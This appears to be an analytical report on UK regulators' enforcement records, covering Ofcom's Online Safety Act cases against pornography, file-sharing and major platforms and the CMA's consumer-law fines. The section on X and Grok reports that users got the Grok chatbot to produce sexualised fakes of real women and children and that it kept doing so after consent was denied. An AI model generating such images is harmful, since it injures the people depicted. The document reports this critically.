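The table sorts the known outcomes, including those Ofcom secured without a formal investigation. It leaves out open cases and companies whose current position is unclear, such as First Time Videos. Ofcom has reported fining the company but not whether the company added age checks.

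| Outcome | After a formal investigation | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Added protections | Score, Trendio, Kick Online, Youngtek | 2 sites showing graphic violence, at least 1 file-sharing site |
| Blocked UK visitors | Itai Tech, Duplanto, Fapello, Xgroovy, the suicide forum, 4 file-sharing services | 7 sites with content harmful to children |
| Closed or changed hands | 8579 LLC (most of its sites) | None known |
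| Carried on | 4chan, AVS Group (some sites, when fined) | 3 services that did not engage with Ofcom |

Blocking the UK is the most common outcome in both columns. The number of services that added protections is probably higher than shown, because Ofcom has said that "several" file-sharing services either added protections or left the UK, but not how many did each.

Formal cases are also only part of Ofcom's work. By late August 2026, Ofcom had investigated more than 100 platforms and fined 10 providers, according to its *UK children protected from more high-risk sites* (2026). These figures are not directly comparable because one provider can run many platforms.

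### Services that added protections

Kick Online, which runs one pornography site, took five months to comply after Ofcom opened its case. It introduced an acceptable age check on 29 December 2025, 40 days after the provisional notice and 44 days before the final decision. Ofcom had fined AVS £1 million earlier that month, so Kick Online had a recent example of the fine it might face.

Kick Online also had a financial reason to act before the decision. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) links the company's lower fine to its compliance, and contrasts Kick Online with 8579 LLC, which was still breaking the law when Ofcom fined it. 8579 LLC also had more sites, so compliance probably explains only part of the difference between the two fines.

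Youngtek acted much faster. Ofcom (2026) found that Youngtek's breach ended on 22 September 2025, 12 days after the investigation opened and eight months before the fine.

Ofcom fined Xgroovy's provider a total of £730,000 about ten months after the site's age-check breach ended in November 2025 (Ofcom, 2026). The announcement's headline, that the site "deploys age checks as Ofcom fines it", could therefore mislead readers about the timing. The provider must have complied about two months after Ofcom opened the case, and it later blocked UK visitors altogether. But it had still not answered Ofcom's information notice when it was fined. A company may fix a problem that anyone can see on its website and still ignore questions that only it can answer.

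Offenders use file-sharing services to distribute child sexual abuse images, so Ofcom wanted these services to use hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of each file with fingerprints of known abuse images. A more flexible version, perceptual hash matching, can recognise a copy that someone has resized or slightly altered. Both depend on a database of known images, so neither will detect new ones.

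In September 2026 Ofcom announced that another file-sharing provider had revised its risk assessment and taken steps to introduce perceptual hash matching. Ofcom had used compliance remediation, in which a provider can make specific improvements or face formal action. The process can protect people sooner than an investigation, and the provider avoids a fine. But Ofcom did not name the site, so outsiders cannot check whether the system works.

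### Services that left the UK

Ofcom accepts blocking UK visitors as an alternative to safety measures, and has closed several cases after a provider did this. One was its investigation into Duplanto, which provides the pornography site pornhaven.ai. Ofcom opened the investigation on 30 July 2025, five days after the site's age-check duty began. Ofcom says Duplanto blocked UK visitors "shortly" after the duty began but gives no exact date, so the block may have come before the investigation.

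Ofcom closed the case eight months later without a finding, but said it would keep monitoring the site and might return to the case. That seems a sensible use of limited staff, since Duplanto could have been in breach for only a short time.

Ofcom closed its investigations into the four file-sharing services in the table (Krakenfiles, Nippydrive, Nippyshare and Nippyspace) after they blocked UK visitors, according to Bristows' *Ofcom publishes update on 11 investigations under the Online Safety Act*.

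Blocking UK users does not always end a case, though. Ofcom fined Itai Tech and the provider of Fapello after both had blocked them. Ofcom (2026) says that Fapello's provider did so after formal enforcement began, when the site had already gone months without proper age checks. A company that blocks UK users early may avoid a fine, but it can still be fined for breaches that happened before the block.

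Seven more sites blocked UK access without a formal investigation. Ofcom has had a taskforce for small but risky services since 2024, and in August 2026 it reported on the taskforce's work with sites that mainly host material harmful to children. Five sites showing graphic violence and two hosting suicide content had blocked UK access, while two other sites showing graphic violence had added age checks. *Seven harmful-content sites block UK access following Ofcom scrutiny* (Howse, 2026) adds that three services received warning letters after failing to engage. Nine of these 12 services had therefore changed their behaviour, although Ofcom chose which results to announce.

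How much a geoblock achieves depends on the harm. On a pornography site, it protects children without a VPN at least as well as an age check would, but it also shuts out adults, who are allowed to see the material. On a file-sharing service, a geoblock makes it harder for people in the UK to find or share abuse images, but the images stay online for everyone else. The block does little for the children in those images, some of whom may be British, so hash matching is the better outcome there.

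A geoblock is also easy to remove, as Griffiths pointed out to the Lords committee, and the suicide forum's block let some UK users through for months. Ofcom has to keep checking these sites for as long as they exist. A site that has built an age check could remove it too, but it has already paid for the system and can keep its UK audience by using it.

### Services that changed hands or carried on

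The clearest example of a change of owner is 8579 LLC, which appears to have transferred four sites to Reply Buzzer. After that, a fifth site, 429.xxx, was inactive, and Ofcom found a continuing breach on only one site, justpornflix.com. Ofcom suspected that the transferred sites still lacked proper age checks, so the change of ownership does not show that children are any safer.

AVS had improved some but not all of its 18 sites by December 2025. 4chan is presumably one of the three companies that were reportedly unchanged in October, and it may be the least typical of the three because it defies Ofcom openly. Other companies can quietly carry on as before, especially if Ofcom does not know who owns them.

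### How many pornography sites have age checks?

The best available figures come from Ofcom's spring 2026 bulletin (Ofcom, 2026). At the end of January 2026, 77 of the top 100 dedicated pornography services had age assurance and another seven had blocked the UK. The other 16 had done neither, six months after the last of the age-check duties took effect.

Age checks are 11 times as common as blocks among these large sites, but blocks are more common among the services that Ofcom pursued. The most likely reason is financial. A site with a large British audience can spread the cost of age checks over many visitors, and would lose a lot of income by leaving. A small site may earn so little from the UK that blocking British visitors is cheaper than checking their ages. Ofcom should therefore expect more withdrawals as it works through smaller services.

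The count has several limits. Ofcom did not explain in the bulletin how it ranked or tested the sites. A site can also have an age check that is easy to defeat, as AVS did. Compliance is uncertain even among the largest sites. Slaughter and May's *Lessons in online safety* reports that the ten most popular adult sites all adopted highly effective checks around the July 2025 deadline. Pornhub is presumably one of them, but Ofcom has been investigating since September 2026 whether its provider, Aylo, has complied.

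Counting sites also does not show what children see. They can look for pornography on smaller sites or general social networks, which the top 100 does not include. They can also use a VPN to get past geoblocks and age checks that apply only to UK visitors.

UK traffic figures would also be inconclusive. If a site added age checks and its UK visits fell by half, some of the missing visitors might have given up, while others might have moved to another site or returned through a VPN. Researchers would need to examine VPN use and visits to both compliant and non-compliant sites. Even then, they would struggle to distinguish children from adults who do not want to prove their age.

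Surveys of children measure more directly whether the law is achieving its purpose, and the results so far are disappointing. On 3 November 2026 Baroness Keeley, who chairs the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, cited a recent Ofcom report which found that children's exposure to harmful material online had not changed significantly in the first nine months of the new duties (*The Online Safety Act*, 2026, uncorrected transcript).

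Age checks on pornography sites may still have worked. Harmful content also includes material about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and violence, much of which children encounter on mainstream social media, so a real fall in visits to pornography sites could have little effect on the overall figure. Nine months is also a short time in which to expect a change. Still, the finding is a reason not to treat the number of sites with age checks as proof that children are safer.

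All of these figures come from Ofcom, which has an interest in showing that its work succeeds. The survey finding is more credible for that reason, because it reflects badly on Ofcom, but there is good reason to want the other figures measured independently. Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee in October that Ofcom had to "share some metrics" on what was happening in the country, because much of the debate relied on anecdote. Ofcom could easily start by publishing the methods and site-by-site results behind the top 100 count, so that outside researchers could repeat it.

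### How much of this was due to enforcement?

Ofcom's fines cannot explain why the largest sites added age checks. They added them around 25 July 2025, five days before Ofcom opened its first cases against pornography sites that carry users' uploads and almost four months before it fined any pornography company. Some publishers had already chosen to block UK users by that spring.

The deadline itself explains much of the compliance, but its effect is hard to separate from that of expected enforcement. Ofcom had already sent its warning letters and opened two investigations, so a large company with a valuable UK business had good reason to comply before Ofcom penalised it as a warning to others. Fewer companies would probably have met the deadline without a regulator to enforce the law.

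Ofcom has a stronger claim to have changed how the smaller services behave. It says that the nine sites its taskforce dealt with changed as a "direct result" of its work, and that the file-sharing services did too. This is plausible, because sites like these had mostly ignored the law when it took effect. The claim would be more convincing if Ofcom published the dates when it contacted each site and when each site changed.

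For the fined companies whose dates are available, the timing suggests that the investigation prompted changes more than the fine did. Of the eight pornography providers fined by October 2026, at least five had added age checks or blocked the UK before Ofcom announced their fines. Youngtek's 12-day response is the most striking case. But Ofcom had chosen some of that month's targets because they had promised age checks and not delivered them. If Youngtek was one of these, it may have been finishing work it had already planned.

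Fining services such as AVS may also help keep their competitors compliant, a benefit that none of these counts would measure. If Ofcom let sites without age checks go on taking visitors from the 77 compliant services, some of the 77 might decide that they could no longer afford to keep their checks.

The evidence supports the claim that a case can succeed even if the company never pays a fine. However, Youngtek, Xgroovy and Kick Online all complied in 2025, when Ofcom had fined only a handful of companies and nobody could know how few would pay. Companies now under investigation can see that most fined providers have paid nothing and that some were reportedly still operating unchanged. They have less reason to fear a fine than Kick Online did, and may not change as readily.

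## What happened when Ofcom investigated the largest platforms?

By the end of November 2026, Ofcom had fined at least 15 providers under the Online Safety Act, but none of the largest platforms. It had opened investigations into several of them that year, including X, Telegram, TikTok, Meta and the owner of Pornhub. The oldest of these cases, which concerns X and the AI chatbot Grok, had been open for almost 11 months by early December, and Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice.

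The X case is also the closest Ofcom has come to acting against a major AI developer. Ofcom found that it could investigate the social network where people shared Grok's images, but had much less power over xAI, which makes Grok.

### The investigation of X over Grok

People can use Grok on its own or through its account on X, Elon Musk's social network. In late 2025, users got Grok to edit photographs of real women and children to remove their clothes, and the fakes spread widely on X, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*. In the UK it is illegal to share an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to possess one of a child, even if AI created it.

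Ofcom acted quickly at first. It contacted X on Monday 5 January 2026 and gave the company until Friday to explain how it was protecting UK users. X met the deadline, and xAI replied the same day. Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on Monday 12 January, after an "expedited assessment" of the evidence (Ofcom, 2026). Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said that the public and the victims "will not accept any delay", according to Roch Valley Radio's *Ofcom investigating X*.

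By 15 January, X said it had introduced measures to stop people using the Grok account to create intimate images. Ofcom welcomed this but kept the case open to find out what had gone wrong. Ofcom probably deserves some credit for the change, which came ten days after it first contacted X. But X also faced worldwide press coverage, political anger and interest from other regulators. The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January.

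The measures did not end the problem. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit fakes were still available on xAI's own Grok platform. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

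Ofcom is investigating whether X assessed the risk of illegal content, took appropriate steps to keep it from UK users, removed it swiftly once aware of it, and protected children from pornography. Because providers must update their risk assessments before making significant changes, Ofcom is examining what X did both before and after the images appeared. These questions all concern how X ran a social network, so Ofcom could find X in breach without deciding whether xAI had trained Grok badly or given it weak safeguards.

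### Why the Act does not cover every chatbot

When Ofcom opened the case, it was also considering whether to investigate xAI. On 3 February, Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone version of Grok because of how the Act defines the services it covers.

The Act does not apply at all to a chatbot that talks to one person at a time, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. If a chatbot can do one of these things, the Act may still cover only part of what it produces:

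| What the chatbot produces | What the Act requires |
|---|---|
| An image that someone posts on a social network | The social network must deal with illegal content and protect children |
| An image that users can share with one another inside the chatbot's own service | The chatbot's provider has the same duties |
| An answer based on a search of several websites | The chatbot's provider has the duties of a search service |
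| Pornography in a private conversation | The chatbot's provider must check users' ages |
| Anything else in a private conversation, without a search | Nothing |

The age-check duty is a poor substitute for a duty to prevent illegal images. It would require xAI to keep children away from any pornography Grok can generate, but an adult who passed the check could still make a fake nude of a colleague. Creating such an image without consent became a crime on 6 February, so the user could be breaking the law while xAI complied with the Online Safety Act.

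In February, Ofcom was still demanding answers from xAI and considering an investigation into the company's age checks. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation of technology companies, summarises the announcement as a finding that xAI was outside Ofcom's jurisdiction. That summary is accurate for the illegal images but too broad for the company as a whole.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, could go further. On the same day, it opened an investigation into both X and xAI. It is looking at how xAI developed Grok as well as how people used it, including whether the companies handled personal data lawfully and built in adequate safeguards. It can do this because the images show real people, whose photographs are personal data. Data protection law would help little with an AI model that was dangerous for some other reason.

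Ofcom was describing the law as of February 2026. It said any change to its powers was a matter for the government and Parliament. Ministers had already promised to look at how chatbots should be regulated, so the limits on Ofcom's powers may have changed since. A later amendment would not ordinarily make xAI liable for images Grok produced before the change took effect.

### How Ofcom tested Grok

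In February and March 2026, Ofcom's researchers tested X and Grok themselves, using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled. Ofcom calls this a behavioural audit. It announced the audit on 17 February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*.

An audit like this lets Ofcom see how a service behaves without relying on what the company says. X had said in January that it had fixed the problem, and a researcher with an ordinary user account could check whether it had. The method is also quick because the company does not have to hand anything over. X knew from the announcement that tests were coming and could in theory have tightened Grok's safeguards for a few weeks, but it would not have known which accounts were Ofcom's.

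The researchers used their own accounts, so they could see only what any user could see. Ofcom needed X's records to learn how many people in the UK had seen the illegal images, what risks X had identified before it added features to Grok, and how quickly X's moderators had responded to complaints. Ofcom sent information notices the week after it opened the case and sent more later.

The audit also came after the harm. Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee in October that working out what Grok had done was difficult, and that "until we got into the investigation, we did not know."

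Ofcom repeated the method in August on Instagram, Facebook, Telegram and, again, X. This time it was gathering evidence for its general priorities on online safety, according to its *Transparency notice* (2026). Ofcom seems to be making outside testing a routine way to monitor large platforms.

### Why Ofcom narrowed the X case

On 14 October, nine months after opening the investigation, Ofcom dropped the part about children. It had found that some users could still see pornography on X even though X had not verified that they were adults. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that this happened only under specific conditions and had no direct connection with the reports about Grok. X fixed the fault as soon as Ofcom raised it.

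Ofcom made no finding on whether X had broken its duties to children, and said it might return to the question. The rest of the case is about illegal content, including intimate images and child sexual abuse material.

X avoided a fine by fixing its breach quickly, but the pornography company Youngtek also fixed its breach quickly and was still fined £500,000. The difference is defensible, because X had age checks that failed in certain circumstances, and pursuing the fault would have delayed a decision about the much more serious images that prompted the investigation. But smaller companies may still notice that X was treated more leniently.

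Ofcom said in an update that it was still gathering evidence and considering whether it had reasonable grounds to believe that X had broken the law, which is the test for a provisional notice. It was therefore not yet ready to decide whether X had met its duties, although The News International reported that the investigation had entered a new phase in which Ofcom would do so. Ofcom hoped to publish another update before the end of the year.

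The X case was still open on 2 December, and Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice after 324 days. Among the pornography cases with known dates, only those against Cyberitic and ZD Media took longer to reach a provisional notice. Ofcom has usually needed two to four months after that to make a final decision, so one on X is unlikely before February 2027. That would be more than a year after Kendall asked Ofcom to finish swiftly.

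### What X promised on hate and terror content

While the Grok case continued, Ofcom reached an agreement with X about a different problem. After an attack on a Manchester synagogue in October 2025, MPs told Ofcom they were worried about posts on X. In December Ofcom began a confidential review of how one large social media platform dealt with illegal hate and terror content. MLex (2025) reports that Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, promised formal and public enforcement if the review found significant concerns. Ofcom planned to finish the review by April 2026 and then look at other platforms, according to PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Investigation Into Major Social Media Platforms Over Illegal Hate Content*.

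Ofcom would not name the platform, but it was probably X. On 15 May 2026 Ofcom (2026) accepted a set of public commitments from the company:

- X will review posts that people report through its UK tool for illegal content, where they suspect hate or terrorism, within 24 hours on average. It will review at least 85% of them within 48 hours.
- It will block UK access to accounts reported for illegal terrorist content if it decides that a terrorist organisation banned in the UK is behind them.
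- It will work with experts on its reporting system, because some organisations could not tell whether X had received their reports.
- It will send Ofcom performance data every quarter for a year.

Good Law Project, a campaign group that had complained to Ofcom about X, said the company had "buckled" under the threat of a formal investigation and massive fines. X promised only to review the content within these times, though the group described this as a promise to remove it. X could review every report within a day, wrongly leave illegal posts online, and still meet the targets. It could also leave a small number of reports waiting for weeks, because one target is an average and the other allows 15% of reports to take longer than 48 hours.

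When Ofcom discussed the first quarterly report on 14 October, X had met its speed targets. But Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation* reports that Ofcom still had concerns about how effectively X took down illegal content and planned to keep talking to the company. A better target would also have covered the accuracy of X's decisions, which Ofcom could test by having independent reviewers check a random sample of reported posts.

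Even so, the agreement was quicker than a formal case. Ofcom got measurable promises from X about five months after starting its review, and X began reporting on them within another five months. The Grok investigation had not produced even a provisional finding in that time. But Ofcom mentions no penalty in its statement for missing the targets, so if X stopped co-operating, Ofcom would probably have to open an investigation and prove a breach of the Act.

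### The investigations of Pornhub and Meta

Ofcom opened cases against two more very large companies in the autumn. On 23 September 2026 it began investigating whether Aylo, the provider of Pornhub, had met its duty to prevent children from encountering pornography. A breach may be harder to prove than in Ofcom's earlier cases against sites with no age checks. If Pornhub introduced checks in July 2025, as its largest competitors did, Ofcom will have to show that the checks were not effective enough or did not cover everyone.

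Ofcom began investigating Meta on 6 October. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into Meta’s compliance with illegal content risk assessment duties* (2026), the case concerns Meta's assessments of the risks from illegal content and the risks to children. The News International's *Meta challenges UK online safety watchdog* (2026) reports that Ofcom is asking whether Meta properly assessed Instants, a new Instagram feature, before launching it in May.

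Ofcom had recently reminded Meta of this duty. In April, it wrote publicly to the services most used by children. Among other things, it demanded that they assess the risks of significant updates before releasing them and tell Ofcom when they had done so, according to Ofcom's *Tech firms’ responses to our call for action to protect children*. Ofcom's *Meta’s children risk assessments* explains that companies must complete an assessment but only have to submit it if Ofcom formally asks. Unless companies tell it, Ofcom may therefore not know whether an assessment exists.

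Ofcom is therefore investigating whether Meta did something before a launch that took place about five months before the case opened. People could use the feature in the meantime because the Act does not let Ofcom hold back a launch.

Neither case has had time to get far. Even if Ofcom moved as quickly as it did against AVS Group, its fastest case against a pornography company, it would not issue a provisional notice to Aylo until 7 December or to Meta until 20 December. Both companies are larger than AVS, and Meta has shown it is willing to fight Ofcom in court.

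Ofcom had opened two other cases against large platforms earlier in the year. On 21 April it began investigating whether Telegram was doing enough about child sexual abuse material. The decision was based partly on evidence from the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, and Ofcom's *Investigation into the provider of Telegram* (2026) also mentions its own assessment of the platform. On 16 July it opened a case about children's exposure to harmful content on TikTok. TikTok uses age inference, which estimates a user's age without a direct check, and Ofcom's *Investigation into TikTok's compliance with duties to protect children* (2026) cites research suggesting that such systems may have missed a significant proportion of children. Ofcom expected to spend at least three months gathering and analysing the evidence.

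### Meta's challenge to the maximum fine

A week after Ofcom opened its case against Meta, the two were in the High Court over how large a fine could be. The hearing began on 13 October and lasted a day and a half. Later that month, Meta, TikTok and X lost their separate challenge to Ofcom's data demands.

Ofcom's fees and the 10% maximum fine both depend on qualifying worldwide revenue. Meta argues that Ofcom defined the term too broadly, and that fees and fines should reflect regulated services in the countries where they operate. *Meta challenges Ofcom's online safety fine maths in UK court* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Meta's lawyer said Ofcom's approach could leave companies like Meta "bearing the vast majority of Ofcom's costs". Law360's *Meta Challenges Ofcom's Worldwide Revenue Fine Formula* reports that Meta also accused Ofcom of giving itself the power to impose penalties of an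 "unprecedented level of magnitude".

The difference could be enormous. Suppose a company earns £100 billion a year from regulated services worldwide, including £5 billion in the UK:

| Revenue that counts | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Worldwide | £10 billion |
| UK only | £500 million |

Meta points out that fines based on UK revenue could still be substantial, and £500 million is hundreds of times Ofcom's largest fine so far. But a company that does only a small part of its business in Britain would have less reason to fear the maximum, and might find it easier to treat a fine as a cost of operating there.

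Meta also objects to how Ofcom calculates fines when it holds several services with the same owner jointly liable. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and if Ofcom could count the revenue of all three, the maximum fine for a breach by one of them would be much higher.

Ofcom says it "struck a careful balance", and that the rules set only the maximum fine, not what a company will actually pay. The children's rights group 5Rights Foundation intervened on Ofcom's side and argued that Parliament meant the Act to be a strong deterrent. Antoniou, the media law lecturer, told Stanciuc that Meta's broadest challenge would be hard to sustain. That seems right, since Parliament wrote "worldwide" into the Act. Meta may have a better chance with its narrower argument about joint liability, because a court could accept it without making the maximum depend on UK revenue alone.

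The court does not appear to have ruled by early December. Ofcom can continue to investigate whether Meta broke the law, but it cannot be certain of the maximum fine until the court rules.

### Why has Ofcom not fined the largest platforms?

On 9 November 2026, Ofcom fined Meta £450,000 under an older law, the Communications Act 2003, for giving inaccurate answers to five questions about WhatsApp's messaging service for businesses. Meta admitted the breach and settled, which reduced the fine by 25% from £600,000, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into Meta’s compliance with statutory requests for information* (2026).

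A company with annual revenue of £100 billion takes in £450,000 in less than three minutes, so the fine would not have worried Meta much. But the fine suggests that Ofcom is willing to penalise a very large company when it has clear evidence. The case took 290 days, about twice as long as the CMA's driving school case, even though both companies admitted what they had done.

One explanation for the lack of fines under the Online Safety Act is that Ofcom is afraid of losing a legal challenge. Cheshire told MPs that Meta was "suing us three times", and described Ofcom's head of legal as one of two people in court against 50 lawyers for Meta, TikTok and X. If Ofcom made a mistake in its first big case, it could lose on appeal and encourage other companies to resist. When Ofcom explained in February why the Grok investigation would take months, it said a fair process would help ensure that its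 decisions "stick".

The other explanation is that Ofcom prefers to persuade large companies to change. In September 2025 the Molly Rose Foundation (2025) complained that, although Ofcom had opened more than 40 investigations, it had relied on its supervisory relationship with large firms. The charity asked Ofcom to consider investigating Meta's risk assessments, arguing that Meta was rushing to deal with risks that an adequate assessment should already have identified. Ofcom opened its investigation of Meta's risk assessment duties 13 months later.

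Ofcom openly defends this preference, mainly on grounds of speed. *Our approach to online safety supervision and compliance* (2026), by two Ofcom directors, gives the example of Snap, whose assessment of illegal content Ofcom considered inaccurate. Ofcom gave Snap a final chance to correct it before opening an investigation, and Snap improved it. After Ofcom's public letter in April, Snap, Meta and Roblox also promised new measures against grooming.

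But persuasion has failed where companies had more to lose. Ofcom also wanted platforms to enforce their own minimum age of 13. By May, none of the companies with that limit had convinced Ofcom that they were doing so effectively, and 84% of children aged 8 to 12 were using at least one of YouTube, Facebook, TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat. Ofcom (2026) then told the government that it would need a clearer legal basis to force them. These platforms would lose many users if they enforced the limit properly, whereas they lose very little by correcting a risk assessment.

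Persuasion is also difficult for outsiders to judge. Ofcom says the legal limits on what it can reveal about companies encourage them to be candid, but the same limits make it hard for the public to tell whether a negotiation is productive or the company is stalling.

The dates suggest that the preference for persuasion mattered more in 2025, when Ofcom was investigating dozens of smaller services. It could not fine a large platform without first opening a case against one. It has since opened several. Most are too recent for the lack of a fine to mean much, but the X case is not. Legal caution may well explain part of the delay in that case, but it is also harder than checking whether a pornography site has an age gate, because Ofcom has to judge whether X's systems for preventing and removing illegal images were good enough.

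## How has the CMA used its power to fine for consumer law breaches?

While Ofcom was still investigating the largest platforms, the CMA finished most of its first consumer cases under the 2024 Act. It opened eight on 17 November 2025 and settled seven within 11 months. All seven companies admitted breaking the law and agreed to pay a fine. The eighth company, the ticket website viagogo, did not seek a settlement, and by early December 2026 the CMA had made only a provisional finding against it.

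### How much has the CMA fined?

The CMA has published several overlapping running totals. The 12-month figures below come from the CMA's *Direct consumer enforcement* (2026). The October figures come from a later post, also titled *Direct consumer enforcement*, by Cochrane (2026), the CMA's executive director for consumer protection. The November figures come from EconoTimes' *UK Watchdog Opens Pricing Investigations Into Gym and Travel Firms* (2026).

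| Date of total | Businesses investigated since April 2025 | Fines | Refunds ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 April 2026 | 14 | £4.7 million | £760,000 |
| 14 October 2026 | 20 | Over £11.8 million | Over £2.3 million |
| 18 November 2026 | 23 | Over £12 million | £2.3 million |

Adding the first two rows would count the largest refund order and one of the largest fines twice. Cochrane's sums, which cover the period "since April 2026", and the 12-month total both include the £4.2 million fine on the AA of 15 April. The seven settled cases led to six fines, because the AA owns two of the businesses. These fines total £11.85 million, which matches Cochrane's figure. That figure excludes the £473,000 fine on Euro Car Parks for ignoring an information notice, because it dates from December 2025. Including it brings the total to about £12.3 million, from seven companies.

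That is more than the roughly £7.8 million that Ofcom has imposed on at least 15 providers under the Online Safety Act. The CMA's fines should also be much easier to collect, because a company has to agree to pay as a condition of settling.

Government research cited by the CMA estimated that hidden fees led people to spend an extra £595 million to £3.5 billion online in 2023. The £2.3 million in refunds is less than 0.4% of the lower figure, so most of the benefit will have to come from companies that change their prices without being investigated.

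### The AA and BSM driving schools

The CMA reviewed more than 400 businesses in 19 sectors before opening the eight cases, according to Slaughter and May's *CMA settles second drip pricing investigation with its direct enforcement toolkit*. Five of the eight were about hidden fees, including the two against the AA and BSM driving schools.

New customers saw the full price, including the £3 booking fee, only at the checkout, after they had chosen their lessons and times and entered their personal details. Returning customers saw the fee separately from the initial price, and the website added the two together on the next page. The CMA found that this affected more than 80,000 learners between April and December 2025.

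When the CMA announced the case, an AA spokesman said the fee was already transparent and in line with the CMA's rules, according to LBC's *CMA’s online pricing investigations*. He said the schools were happy to tell customers about the fee earlier and had already started to do so. Less than five months later, the AA admitted the breach.

Settling early saved the company £2.8 million. The refunds averaged about £9 per customer, and the company had to pay them automatically to the card each customer had used, or by cheque if that failed. Automatic payment matters because few people would fill in a form to recover £9.

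The £4.2 million fine was more than five times the amount refunded. The CMA's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, said that with the new powers "it will never pay to break the law". That was true of the AA's booking fee during the months for which the CMA could fine the company.

### The other five settlements

StubHub UK, a ticket resale site, added unavoidable delivery and service fees only at the end of checkout. Lewis Silkin's *Another costly penalty as CMA continues its drip pricing crackdown* (2026) reports that the breach lasted from 6 April to 7 December 2025 and that more than 50,000 customers are due refunds. The CMA's settlement announcements do not give a total for these refunds, but subtracting the refunds in the other cases from the £2.3 million total leaves roughly £500,000, or about £10 per customer.

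Marks Electrical, an online appliance shop, used pre-ticked boxes to sell recycling and unwrapping services. Gold's Gym left a joining fee out of the advertised cost of its annual membership.

The other two cases concerned false urgency. Retail Times' *Why are online retailers being fined for unlawful sales tactics?* (2026) explains that the furniture retailer Wayfair advertised 24-hour flash sales, but some products cost the same or less after the sale ended. Appliances Direct, owned by Buy It Direct, told customers that discounts were for a limited time, but the same codes kept reappearing over many days.

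| Company | Final notice | Days since opening | Fine before discount | Fine imposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AA (two cases) | 15 April 2026 | 149 | £7 million | £4.2 million |
| Marks Electrical | 15 June 2026 | 210 | £1.2 million | £720,000 |
| StubHub UK | 23 June 2026 | 218 | £1.482 million | £889,200 |
| Gold's Gym | 29 September 2026 | 316 | £75,000 | £45,000 |
| Wayfair | By 14 October 2026 | Up to 331 | – | £4.8 million |
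| Buy It Direct | By 14 October 2026 | Up to 331 | – | £1.2 million |

Wayfair, Buy It Direct and Gold's Gym will together refund more than £440,000. The StubHub and Gold's Gym dates come from the CMA's *StubHub UK* (2025) and *Gold's Gym (UK) Limited* (2025). The law firm Wiggin is the source for the StubHub fine before the discount.

The median time for the six companies was at most about nine months, so the CMA is usually slower than it was in the AA case. Ofcom's median for its pornography cases was not much longer, at about ten months, even though none of those companies had settled.

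The two cases about false urgency may have taken longer because the breach is harder to detect. One visit to a website can reveal a hidden fee, but proving that a sale never ended requires checking the price again after the deadline. This difference doesn't explain the delay in the Gold's Gym case, which concerned a simple joining fee and ended in the smallest fine.

### How the CMA set Marks Electrical's fine

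The CMA's *Final Infringement Notice* (2026) on Marks Electrical shows in detail how a settlement works. When a customer added a washing machine or similar product to the online basket, the website often added a charge for removing the old appliance, disposing of the packaging, or both. Customers who did not want these services had to untick a box. UK law has banned this practice since June 2014.

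The company turned off the pre-ticked boxes on the day the CMA opened its case. But the CMA still needed to know how many people had paid, how much, and who had made the decision. It sent an information notice the same day and a second one in February.

The answers showed that 39,736 orders had included at least one of the charges since April 2025, costing customers £601,914 in total. They also showed that the chief executive personally decided which services to pre-select and told the IT team verbally. The CMA therefore rated the company's culpability as high, although it accepted that the company had not set out to break the law.

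The CMA then worked out the fine in five steps:

1. It chose a starting point as a percentage of the company's UK turnover, which was £117 million in the 2024–25 financial year. The percentage can be up to 30% and depends on harm and culpability. The CMA rated the harm as moderate.
2. It considered whether the company's size, or the need to deter it and others, called for an adjustment.
3. It considered any aggravating or mitigating factors.
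4. It checked that the result was proportionate and below the legal maximum.
5. It applied the settlement discount.

The first four steps produced a fine of £1.2 million, or about 1% of UK turnover. The 40% discount then reduced it to £720,000. Besides making the usual admission and promise not to appeal, the company agreed to a shorter procedure and to refund customers. It would lose the discount if it broke these conditions.

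The case cost Marks Electrical about £1.3 million in total. That is more than twice what it had charged customers for the services, and about 30% of the £4.4 million in cash it held in March 2026. According to Marks Electrical's *Conclusion of CMA Investigation*, the company had six months to pay the fine and would use existing cash.

Even so, the practice may have been profitable over the longer term. The company had used pre-ticked boxes continuously since June 2019, but the CMA could not penalise anything before April 2025. At the 2025 rate, the charges would have brought in nearly £1 million a year. The company may have sold less in earlier years, and it had to pay staff to provide the services, but it could well have kept more than the case cost it. Bristows' *CMA fines Marks Electrical over consumer breach as bigger penalties loom* predicts larger fines, because later cases can cover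 longer breaches.

The CMA chose to impose a fine rather than accept a promise to stop, partly because the rule was clear and had been in force for years. It also wanted to protect competitors that had followed the rule and given up the extra income.

### Viagogo, the company that has not settled

Comparing viagogo with StubHub is the best available test of how much settlement affects how long a case takes. Both companies resell tickets, and the CMA opened both cases on the same day over the same type of hidden fee. The CMA finished the StubHub case in 218 days. It took 367 days to announce even a provisional finding against viagogo, on 19 November 2026.

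The CMA (2026) believes that viagogo added booking fees, taxes and other mandatory costs late in checkout on three websites. This is the first case under the new powers to reach a provisional infringement notice without the company seeking settlement talks.

Viagogo can now reply in writing, inspect the CMA's evidence and attend a hearing. Three people will make the final decision, at least two of whom will have had no part in the investigation since its launch. A final decision before the end of 2026 therefore looks unlikely, and an appeal could add many months.

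The comparison with StubHub is imperfect because the viagogo case covers two companies and three websites, so the CMA probably had more evidence to gather. But the delay may also have harmed customers more. According to the CMA's provisional findings, the conduct stopped on one site in December 2025, lasted until at least July 2026 on another, and was still going on at the third when the CMA issued its notice, a year after the investigation opened. By contrast, StubHub's breach ended 20 days after its case began.

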